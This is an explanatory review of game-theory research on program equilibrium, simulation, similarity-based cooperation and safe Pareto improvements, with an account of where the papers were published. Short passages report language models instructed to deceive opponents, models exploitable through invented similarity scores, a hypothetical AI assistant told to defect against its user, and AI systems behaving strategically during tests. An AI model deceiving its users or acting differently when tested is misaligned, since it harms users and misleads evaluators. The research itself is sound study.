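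Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, using one of his random numbers that every simulation of him within a single program will share. However many rounds another pirate simulates, they all show the same decision, so she catches him at most three quarters of the time. The third pirate also catches him at most three quarters of the time, independently of her. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so with probability 9/16, and pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise he gets 14 when he defects and 10 when he doesn't, so his average is

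9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × (3/4 × 14 + 1/4 × 10) = 10.75.

If they respond by defecting too, he averages about 10.66, because in this game at most two defectors can get 14 each and pirate 1 comes first. Either way, he does better than the 10 he gets by cooperating.

### What no simulator can do

A cleverer program might catch pirate 1 more often, so Cooper and colleagues consider every program that uses the others' code only by running it, and runs it only against the submitted programs or other programs of this kind. They call these programs simulationist. Without the restriction on opponents, a program could learn about an opponent's text indirectly, by simulating how the opponent responds to a program that compares text.

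A simulationist can be better than the algorithm above. Suppose a sender has $3 and can keep it or send it to a receiver, which doubles it to $6. The receiver can return $4 or keep everything. If the sender simulates the receiver once and sends the money only if the simulation returns it, a receiver who is greedy with probability g gets an average of

(1 − g)(2 + 4g) dollars.

The receiver's expected payoff is highest at g = 1/4, where it is $2.25, so the receiver does better by sometimes cheating than by always returning $4 and keeping $2. If the sender runs two independent simulations and requires both to return the money, the receiver's expected payoff is (1 − g)²(2 + 4g), which is highest when g = 0. The sender can safely run two simulations here because the receiver's program always returns the money and runs no simulations itself.

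Even so, no set of simulationist programs can sustain cooperation between the pirates without shared random numbers. The proof assigns each program a depth, the length of the longest chain of simulations inside its run, which depends on the program's random numbers. If a pirate defects only when his program's depth is at least t, another program can detect this only when its own depth is at least t + 1, because it has to simulate a run of depth at least t.

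Let t be the greatest depth that pirate 1's program reaches at least three quarters of the time, and suppose he defects whenever it gets that deep. If the others punish him by defecting, he still averages at least 3/4 × 14 = 10.5. They therefore have to hire lawyers, and both must do so for it to work. Write p for his probability of defecting and s for the probability that pirate 2 notices. Even if pirate 3 always notices, pirate 1 loses 1 when pirate 2 also does and gains an average of 4p when pirate 2 doesn't. Deterring him requires

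4p(1 − s) ≤ s, or s ≥ 4p/(4p + 1).

Since p is at least 3/4, s must also be at least 3/4, so pirate 2's program must reach depth t + 1 at least three quarters of the time. But pirate 2 could then defect at that depth. By the same argument, deterring him requires pirate 1's program to reach depth t + 2 at least three quarters of the time, which contradicts the choice of t.

The proof assumes that programs can't punish by running forever. Tennenholtz's programs can sustain the pirates' cooperation without shared random numbers, because they compare text and so always detect any change to a submitted program. Simulation is less sensitive to harmless differences in code, but without shared random numbers it can't reproduce everything that comparing text achieves. Exactly which payoffs simulationist programs can reach is still unknown.

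### What the players have to arrange

All these results assume that the players want to reveal their code and can prove that they will run it. Trading firms, for instance, mostly keep their algorithms secret, because one side's gain is usually the other's loss. As an example of a more willing participant, Oesterheld gives a charity that publishes the program it uses to decide how much to donate.

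Simulation requires less than proof in one respect, because a program can run a neural network that nobody understands. Oesterheld's two-player program only needs to be able to run its opponent. The version for several players also has to control the random numbers that the simulated programs receive. If those numbers are shared, the players must agree on where they come from and how to use them. Filan pointed out that there are many public sources of randomness. If two players use different sources, they are in the same position as players without shared random numbers, although their programs will still finish.

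The players could create the shared list themselves. Each would put a random string of bits in her program, and the programs would combine the strings so that no player could control the result by choosing her own string. Cooper and colleagues note a flaw in this scheme. A string of limited length can produce only a limited number of different lists, which limits the number of earlier rounds. If a program could determine that it had reached this limit, it could rule out being in a simulation and safely defect. Cooper and colleagues hope that determining this would take too much computation when the strings are long, and they leave the question for later research.

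The algorithm can also take too long to run. With three players and ten earlier rounds, the algorithm as written would run 4¹⁰ simulations, more than a million, although only 30 of them are different. For small values of ε, the average running time is infinite, even though the process always ends. Storing and reusing each result solves this, and the average running time then grows no faster than a power of 1/ε, provided the policies themselves are quick to compute. For the two-player program, Oesterheld suggested that a good compiler could detect the pattern and skip most of the simulations.

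### Language models as authors and readers

According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing opponents' code proved so unreliable in a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament that the top finishers ignored it. A later tournament gave entrants a safe way to simulate opponents instead. In the 2026 paper's game, players write their strategies in ordinary prose, and a language model interprets them.

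Language models can already read program code fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% of the time when they scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on programs that randomise, a drawback for Oesterheld's approach because his program relies on chance.

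Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program could read the opposing program and played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The model then received its opponent's code and the results and wrote a new program, ten times in all. The researchers instructed some instances to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

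The deceptive instances made more attempts to exploit their opponents but didn't earn substantially more than them. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first of the ten matches. After that, the programs became simpler and mostly resembled tit for tat, responding to earlier moves instead of code. In a simulation where the more successful types became more common, all-honest and all-deceptive populations were both stable.

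This is weak evidence about program equilibrium, because a program that plays ten rounds can reward and punish its opponent without reading any code. Tit for tat is also common in training data. In a second game, players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour. There, the instances told only to maximise their payoff eventually replaced both other types. A single-round test, where a program can learn about its opponent only from the code, would be closer to the situation Tennenholtz and Oesterheld described.

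## Cooperation when players see each other only in part

Few companies would show a rival all of their source code. Oesterheld, Conitzer and their co-authors have also studied players who know less about each other's programs. One player might pay to test what the other's program will do, or both might learn only how similar their programs are. Players may even be unable to predict what their own delegates will do.

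### Paying to simulate the other player

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) imagine that Alice has $100,000 in savings that earn no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split. If Bobble has told it to defect, it takes everything, so Alice loses $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. If Alice walks away, neither gains anything.

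In every equilibrium of this game, Bobble would probably defect, so Alice walks away. If Bobble shares some of the AI's code, Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and find out what it will do. If she pays, she hires the AI only if it will cooperate.

In the new equilibrium, both sides randomise. Simulating saves Alice $100,000 whenever the AI would have defected, so it is worth exactly its price if Bobble defects 7% of the time. Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating. It expects the same from defecting if Alice trusts it blindly one time in six, since $150,000 / 6 = $25,000. So Alice simulates five times in six, and on average she gains

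0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000 = $16,250.

If the price fell to $1,000, Alice would still simulate five times in six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent. Bobble would defect only 1% of the time, and Alice's average gain would rise to $23,750. At prices above $20,000, this equilibrium disappears because simulating costs Alice more than the deal is worth. The old equilibrium, in which Alice walks away without simulating, remains at any positive price.

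Kovařík and colleagues prove that letting one player simulate the other can help both whenever the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the simulated player. This means that both would do better than in any equilibrium without simulation if the simulated player could openly commit to an action and the other then chose her best reply. In such games, given a condition on ties, simulation creates an equilibrium that both prefer to all the equilibria without it, as long as simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

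Simulation harms both sides when cooperation depends on a secret. Suppose two people can start a business worth 100 to each. The first protects the profits with a four-letter password, which the second may try to guess. A wrong guess means prison, so without simulation the second doesn't guess and the business goes ahead. If the second can easily simulate the first's choice of password, he will steal the money. The first foresees this and refuses to start the business.

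A player can also suffer from her own ability to simulate. In one game, her opponent always does better by playing Left, and her best reply gives her 2 and him 1. If she can see his choice, he can play Right instead, knowing that her best reply will then give her 1 and him 2. For games in general, it is co-NP-hard to tell whether simulation adds an equilibrium that is at least as good for both players as every old one. (A problem is co-NP-hard if it is at least as hard as confirming the "no" answers to any NP problem.)

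The model assumes that simulation is perfectly accurate and reveals even the results of the other player's random choices. It also assumes that Bobble can't simulate Alice and that its AI can't tell a test from the real game. In practice, Bobble could hand over fake code or change the code after the test.

### Simulations inside simulations

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), the same three researchers describe a device that simulates the two players playing the game and shows both of them the result before they act.

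A single simulation doesn't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents who have watched a simulation know that they are real and that nobody will react to what they do, so they defect. The simulated agents can foresee this, so they gain nothing by cooperating.

The device therefore lets the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on. At each level, it runs another simulation with probability p; otherwise, the agents must act at once. Agents who have watched three nested simulations can't tell whether they are real or whether another pair is watching them. Only the real pair's actions affect the payoffs.

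Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1 and a lone defector gets 5. Each agent cooperates unless some simulation has shown a defection. An agent who has seen only cooperation is real with probability 1 − p, in which case defecting gets her 5. If she is simulated, the agents above her will see her defect and will defect themselves, so the real payoff will be 1. Defecting is therefore worth

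5(1 − p) + p = 5 − 4p,

while cooperating is worth 3. She cooperates if p is at least 1/2. If p is 0.99, defecting is worth only 1.04.

The same calculation applies to a repeated game that continues after each round with probability p. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real choice to the last. Kovařík and colleagues prove that the two games are strategically equivalent, meaning that any set of strategies has the same expected payoffs in both. The folk theorem for repeated games therefore also applies to the game with simulations, for any number of players. The unfair equilibria of repeated games exist there too, such as one in which a player must accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations below her is divisible by ten.

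The main rules for self-locating belief agree about this game because an agent chooses only after seeing how many levels lie below her, and at most one pair of agents ever sees that number. Generalised thirding and generalised double halfing both assign probability pⁿ(1 − p) to there being n more levels above her. Her reason for cooperating is also causal, since others may see what she does and react to it. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem can therefore accept that reason.

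Cooperation breaks down if everyone knows that the device never runs more than, say, three simulations. Agents who see three simulations know they are real, so they defect, and this removes the reason to cooperate for agents who see fewer.

The agents must also be unable to tell a simulation from reality. This is easy to arrange in one of the paper's examples, in which Alice and Bob let Cecile donate up to $100,000 for each of them. They give her programs whose only input is a list of earlier donations and whose output is a number. If the agents instead had to send the money from their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems.

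### Seeing only how similar the other player is

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld, Conitzer and colleagues limit what each player sees of the other to a single number. Two principals each submit a policy to play for them. Each policy receives a noisy measure of how different the two policies are, then chooses an action.

In their prisoner's dilemma, cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting gives oneself 1. Each principal chooses a threshold, and her policy cooperates if the observed difference is at most that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two principals' thresholds plus noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

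If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate and each principal gets 3. If one principal lowers hers to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1, so her policy cooperates only when the noise is at most 0.8, and the other policy only when it is at most 0.9. She gains 0.2 because her policy defects more often, but loses 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 because the other policy also defects more often. She loses more if she lowers her threshold further, and if she raises it, the other policy sometimes defects and she gains nothing. Two thresholds of 1 are therefore an equilibrium.

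Any other shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, but with less cooperation. Any pair of thresholds at or below 0 is an equilibrium too, in which both players always defect. The kind of noise also affects how much the policies can cooperate. If cooperation gives the other player only 2 and the noise follows a bell curve, they can cooperate at most half of the time in equilibrium.

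The paper also proves a folk theorem. Any way of playing the game that gives each player more than her minimax payoff is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. But these measures can be strange. To sustain an agreement in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates two thirds of the time, the proof uses a measure under which their two policies count as identical and a policy counts as different from its own copy.

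More natural measures lead to fairer results. Suppose the game is symmetric and has additively separable payoffs. Suppose also that the measure treats the players alike, is lowest for copies, and gives no useful information about the other policy when it is high. Then the players get equal payoffs in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both of them. If one principal were getting less, she could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

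### Training networks to cooperate with similar ones

To test whether neural networks could learn this, the researchers built a harder prisoner's dilemma. Each action is a mathematical function, and the closer a network's function is to a particular target, the more the network cooperates. Each network gets −1 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. The networks took turns learning to do as well as possible against each other's current policy.

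In 26 runs that started from random networks, the networks essentially always ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. Of these runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77. The two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, which fits the theorem about equal payoffs.

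Pretraining taught the networks to cooperate with similar policies and defect against different ones, a pattern that would rarely arise by chance. A network has no incentive to learn this pattern unless its opponent already follows it. The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining but partly unlearned this cooperation when they played each other. The researchers warn that practice against random opponents may not prepare a network for a trained, uncooperative opponent.

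The setting resembles a prisoner's dilemma against a twin, in which followers of EDT cooperate and followers of CDT defect. The paper avoids that dispute by focusing on which policies the principals should submit. A principal who changes her policy causes the other policy to observe a greater difference, so even a follower of CDT can see a reason to submit a cooperative policy.

The dispute applies directly to language models, since they choose acts and not policies. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde, Conitzer and colleagues gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was. Six models always defected at a similarity score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini always defected, often reasoning that it couldn't affect the other player's choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated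 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at the highest scores.

Kundu and colleagues define an equilibrium for such players. An agent who changes her strategy assumes that the other makes the same change with probability b and otherwise keeps its current strategy. At b = 0 this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and at b = 1 the agents must play the best strategy they could share. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation is stable if b is at least 2/3. An agent who slightly raises her probability of defecting gains 2 per unit of probability, but she expects to lose 3b per unit because the other agent may do the same.

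The models' cooperation often depended little on real similarity. Gemini and Claude responded even to random scores, and three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. An opponent could exploit such models by inventing a high score, whereas the 2022 theory assumes the similarity measure is credible.

### Improving a game without predicting it

All the folk theorems leave players with many agreements to choose from. To pick one that benefits everybody, the players would have to know what would happen without it, and they may disagree about that. Two drivers who each expect the other to swerve won't agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), Oesterheld and Conitzer look for agreements that don't require such a prediction.

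In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a delegate, who decides whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. If only one country arms, it invades and gets 5 while the other gets −5. Arming is therefore always better, so both delegates will arm. If both then demand the desert, they go to war. Neither country knows whether its delegate will demand the desert.

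The countries can agree to change their delegates' instructions. The delegates may no longer raise armies, and each must treat two unarmed demands as being as bad as war, with a payoff of −3. To the delegates, this game has the same payoffs as the armed one, so they should play it in the same way. For the countries, the results are:

| What the delegates do | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs without armies |
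|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The new instructions leave neither country worse off, whatever the delegates would have done, and they leave both better off if there would have been a war. If the delegates would have played the game's symmetric equilibrium, in which each demands the desert a quarter of the time, the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know this to agree to the instructions.

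Let Π(G) be the outcome when the delegates play a game G as they see fit. A game G′ is a *safe Pareto improvement* on G if, for every player i,

uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) with certainty,

where uᵢ is the original player's own utility. To prove such a claim, Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the delegates. Removing a strictly dominated action, one that is worse than some other action whatever the others do, doesn't change how they play. They also play two games in corresponding ways if the games are isomorphic, meaning that they differ only in the names of the actions and in the scale and starting point of each player's utility.

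Each country's instruction has to depend on the other's, or one could send an army against an unarmed neighbour. The countries can make their instructions conditional by using programs that read each other. Each program tells its delegate to play the new game if the other program does the same, and otherwise to arm and demand the desert. If the delegates would get at least the minimax payoffs by default, every safe Pareto improvement is possible in some program equilibrium.

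The agreement fails if the delegates only pretend to fear both countries demanding the desert without armies. A delegate who cares about the country's real payoffs would always demand it, because without armies demanding yields 1 or 2, while refraining yields 0 or 1. Both countries would then get 1, and a country that would have got 2 by default would be worse off. The delegates must also be unable to make further commitments of their own. The names of actions might also influence the delegates, who might then play isomorphic games differently.

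Deciding whether these two assumptions imply a nontrivial safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete, even with two players, because it involves matching the pattern of payoffs in the reduced game to some other part of the original game. The problem is easy if few actions survive the removal of dominated ones. It is also easy if the delegates can play with meaningless tokens that the countries then translate into any mixture of real outcomes, because the countries only have to check whether some outcome that might occur is worse for everyone than a feasible alternative.

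In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, a TARK conference paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) extend the idea to a principal who chooses which game others will play and can have any preferences. She might care about only one player, or about her own profit. To compare games, she combines assumptions about how pairs of them correspond. For example, if the players would treat games 1 and 2 alike, and games 2 and 3 alike, she can compare games 1 and 3.

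With arbitrary assumptions, deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete, since the claim has to hold for every way of playing the games that fits the assumptions. Simple rules like the one above can also fail to yield some valid conclusions. But for most natural assumptions, including the two about delegates, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the rules yield every valid conclusion, and do so efficiently when there are finitely many games.

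### Promises that others can check

It may be impossible to verify what a delegate wants, especially if the delegate is a person. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) therefore uses only promises that others can check by watching the game. The players can promise to carry out a particular mixture of real actions for each result of a choice of tokens, and then choose the tokens themselves. A court could enforce such a promise without knowing anyone's motives.

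Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add side payments. In their version of Chicken, player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose this, because swerving is always better. But the players can use it to improve the other outcomes:

| Tokens chosen | Ordinary payoffs | New payoffs | What the players do |
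|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 4 |

Every payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, so the token game is isomorphic to ordinary Chicken and no outcome is worse for either player. In tests on random games, safe improvements were considerably more common with side payments than with earlier methods. The players could also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the tokens. This makes a safe improvement possible in almost any game where the players' total payoff can vary.

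The players must still agree on one safe improvement when there are several, which can bring back the disagreement they were trying to avoid. Side payments are also risky if each player can promise them alone. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) gives an example in which player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 0 if only player 2 swerves, while player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2 if only player 1 swerves. Player 1 promises to pay 20 if she swerves and player 2 goes straight. Swerving is now always worse for her, so player 2 has to swerve, and their total payoff is 2 instead of 3. The paper proposes holding a vote before the game, in which either player can cancel all the promised payments.

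## What peer review and later readers made of the papers

In peer review, an editor or conference committee asks other researchers, usually anonymous, whether a paper is worth publishing. Oesterheld and Conitzer have put most of their joint work through this process, mainly at computer science conferences. Only one of the fifteen joint papers listed here appeared in a philosophy journal.

The table draws on DBLP, which covers computer science, on ML Anthology's *Oesterheld, Caspar*, and on rankdblp, whose list runs into 2026.

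| Year | Paper | Where it appeared | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, 2021 | *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* | AISafety at IJCAI; *Philosophical Quarterly* | Workshop, then philosophy journal |
| 2020 | *Minimum-Regret Contracts* | WINE | Economics and computing conference |
| 2020, 2021 | *Decision Scoring Rules* | WINE; COMSOC | Conference, then workshop |
| 2021, 2022 | *Safe Pareto Improvements* | AAMAS; *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* | AI conference, then AI journal |
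| 2022 | *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable?* | None listed | Working paper |
| 2023 | *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* | IJCAI | AI conference |
| 2023 | *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* | IJCAI | AI conference |
| 2023 | *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* | NeurIPS | AI conference |
| 2023 | *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* | TARK | Conference on rationality and knowledge |
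| 2024 | *Imperfect-Recall Games* | IJCAI | AI conference |
| 2024 | *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* | None listed | Preprint |
| 2024 | *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy?* | None listed | Preprint |
| 2025 | *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* | AAAI | AI conference |
| 2025 | *Choosing What Game to Play* | TARK | Conference on rationality and knowledge |
| 2025 | *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* | None listed | Preprint |

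Bibliographies such as DBLP omit some informal meetings. DBLP has no entry for the COMSOC version of *Decision Scoring Rules*, for example, so Oesterheld and Conitzer may have presented some of the preprints at workshops too.

rankdblp also grades the venues. AAAI, IJCAI and NeurIPS get its top grade, A*, while AAMAS gets an A, TARK a B and WINE no grade at all. These grades belong to the conferences, and a small specialised meeting can have well-qualified referees. Conitzer's CV gives a more direct measure of selectivity for one paper: AAMAS accepted 25% of submissions in 2021, the year it took *Safe Pareto Improvements*.

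### From a safety workshop to a philosophy journal

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* first appeared in 2020 at AISafety, a workshop held with the IJCAI conference. The *Philosophical Quarterly* published its version online on 23 January 2021 and included it in the October issue, on pages 701 to 716.

Oesterheld and Conitzer were still adding sources shortly before publication. They give 27 November 2020 as the date they consulted six of their online references and 6 January 2021 for two more, and they cite a 2021 paper by Joar Skalse. The University of Oxford's record of their article gives 1 January 2021 as the acceptance date. That date may be a placeholder, or they may have added references after acceptance.

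The referees' reports are confidential. Oesterheld and Conitzer thank Jesse Clifton, Sven Neth, Johannes Treutlein and the referees for helpful comments, but don't say what anyone asked them to change. Less than three pages of the article are about the two scenarios, and about nine are about replies that a causal decision theorist might make. Some of those nine pages may answer points the referees raised, but nothing public shows which.

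Oesterheld and Conitzer call the sale a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT, but they say the same of the Monday fee only "to some extent". They acknowledge they may have missed some lines of defence.

Oxford University Press, which publishes the journal, listed the article in its "Best of Philosophy" for 2021. Conitzer includes this among his awards, and Carnegie Mellon University among his accomplishments. The listing suggests that the publisher thought well of the article, but a prize from independent judges would be stronger evidence of its quality.

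### What the referees could vouch for

By accepting the article, the journal endorsed it as new, clearly argued and, as far as the referees could tell, free of serious mistakes. The central proof is easy to check, since a few lines of algebra show that a follower of orthodox CDT buys a box. A referee who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem could doubt that this makes CDT wrong and still recommend the article as a challenge that defenders of CDT ought to answer.

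Acceptance by a philosophy journal is not enough to refute a theory, since journals have accepted arguments for both conclusions. *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* published Spencer and Wells's defense of taking both boxes, while the *Journal of Philosophy* published Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares's defense of a theory that takes one box. Conitzer has published a Dutch book against EDT in *Synthese*, as well as the one against CDT with Oesterheld.

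Conitzer's *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2015, but Zhang was still defending the halfer position in 2026.

Referees can settle more in computer science, where a paper's main claims are often theorems, but acceptance doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked every step. AI conferences limit the length of papers, so proofs often go in appendices, which reviewers generally aren't required to read. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper and colleagues use an appendix even for the proof that their programs always finish running against one another. The main text gives the intuition, so a reviewer could judge whether the result was plausible without following the full proof.

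Most of the conferences in the table keep their reviews confidential too, but NeurIPS posts the reviews of accepted papers on OpenReview. In 2023 it accepted *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* for its main conference track. The preprint was titled *Similarity-based Cooperation*, but the change of title isn't evidence that reviewers wanted it.

### One page at WINE

WINE, a conference on internet economics, accepted two papers by Oesterheld and Conitzer in 2020. *Minimum-Regret Contracts* takes up fourteen pages of the proceedings and *Decision Scoring Rules* takes up one. Conferences on economics and computing often let authors print just an abstract so that they can still submit the full paper to a journal. Referees normally read a full submission in either case, so the length of the printed entry doesn't indicate how much they read or how highly they rated the work.

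The full paper followed in 2021 at COMSOC, a workshop on computational social choice, which studies how to combine many people's preferences or judgements by computer. Oesterheld and Conitzer had updated it by then, since it cites a 2021 preprint on decision markets. Neither DBLP nor rankdblp lists a journal version.

A referee would have had to judge how much of this paper was new, because several people had already worked on the problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer say that, as far as they know, Othman and Sandholm were the first to study proper decision scoring rules. That work covered only decisions with two possible outcomes, where the question of what an expert could reveal besides the expected utility doesn't arise. Chen, Kash and colleagues had also considered experts who recommend a single act, but had not worked out which payment rules are proper when the principal wants the highest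 expected utility.

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe the proper rules in five equivalent ways. Two follow existing work, and one of those two directly applies Frongillo and Kash's general theorem. The other three describe the payment as a sale of shares, and Oesterheld and Conitzer say they had not seen them in this form. The paper's originality therefore lies mainly in its proof of how little information an expert can have a positive reason to reveal, and in its use of shares to make the result easy to understand.

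*Safe Pareto Improvements* went from a conference to a journal: it appeared at AAMAS in 2021 and in an AI journal the following year.

### Two papers without a venue

The two papers that deal most directly with self-locating belief are among those with no listed venue. *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?* has circulated as a working paper since 2022, and neither DBLP nor rankdblp lists it. Cooper and colleagues posted *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* on 7 November 2024 and revised it on 20 November; rankdblp lists it only as a preprint.

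None of this shows that a journal or conference rejected either paper. Oesterheld and Conitzer may not have submitted them, or may still be waiting for a decision. But without a referee's approval to rely on, readers have to judge the proofs for themselves.

Other researchers have used the working paper anyway. Tewolde and colleagues based their first complexity results on its two pairings of a decision theory with a belief rule, and IJCAI accepted their paper in 2023. The reviewers were judging the new complexity results, so the acceptance is at most indirect support for the working paper. The IJCAI paper is also weaker evidence of outside interest because Oesterheld and Conitzer co-wrote it.

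A forum post, *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, defends people who follow EDT and use generalised thirding or a similar rule for their beliefs. It cites Briggs's 2010 paper and "Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024)" for the objection that such people are open to Dutch books. The 2024 citation is probably to a later version of the working paper, which no journal has yet published.

### Who has taken up the work

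PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, listed four citations of *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* in March 2025, four years after publication. This low count probably leaves out most citations from computer science and all discussion on blogs, where Schwarz has written about the sale. Much of the published debate among philosophers also concerns Spencer and Wells's Frustrater rather than the sale, and a philosopher who answers the Frustrater may have answered the sale too without needing to cite it. Spencer, who credits Oesterheld and Conitzer in a later argument against CDT, is the clearest example of a philosopher building on their article.

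AI alignment researchers knew the argument before publication because drafts had circulated among them. When Oesterheld announced the published version to them, he said that most of them had probably already rejected orthodox CDT. He suggested that they send the paper to friends who still accepted the theory and tell him what those friends said. Agreement among these researchers is therefore weak evidence that the argument persuades people who accept orthodox CDT.

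One of these readers proposed a version without boxes, in which someone plays rock-paper-scissors against a skilled predictor, winning $6 for each victory and paying $5 for each defeat. Somebody might really offer this bet, unlike a sale of mysterious boxes. Oesterheld agreed that the two problems are basically the same. A player who thinks the opponent is equally likely to make each of the three moves expects to gain about 33 cents a round. But against an opponent as good as the online program mentioned in the article, which won 61% more often than it lost, the player loses about 79 cents on average in each round that isn't a tie.

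The papers on game theory have mostly led to further work by Oesterheld and Conitzer's own collaborators. Kovařík, Conitzer and other colleagues returned to the simulation model in a 2025 AAMAS paper about players who can randomise unpredictably, which the original model had ruled out. In a NeurIPS paper the same year, Kovařík, Conitzer and colleagues argued that people who test AI systems should allow for systems that behave strategically during the test. In a refereed paper, Cooper and colleagues describe their programs with shared random numbers as a way to carry out the joint simulations of the preprint *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* without a central device. Hudson, who criticised decision scoring rules and proposed an alternative, had also written a paper with Oesterheld.

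Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes a programme for testing which arrangements get language models to cooperate. The programme began with CoopEval, a set of tests that Tewolde and others presented at the ICML conference in 2026, and it includes the experiments in which models learn how similar another player is to themselves. Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis's method for solving games with imperfect recall is one of the few recent contributions from outside this group of researchers.

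Surveys of AI safety research tend to mention the pair for their work on interacting agents. Shallow Review's *Theory for aligning multiple AIs* names Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer among the researchers developing game theory for a world with many strategic AI systems. AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the second of Filan's interviews, covers two papers on programs that read each other's code. The list and the podcast show that people in the field find the work relevant, but neither involves checking the proofs.

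Anthropic has used Oesterheld's question set on Newcomb-like problems to test its own models, so the set has reached AI developers more directly than any of the joint papers. But rankdblp lists the paper that introduced it only as a preprint.
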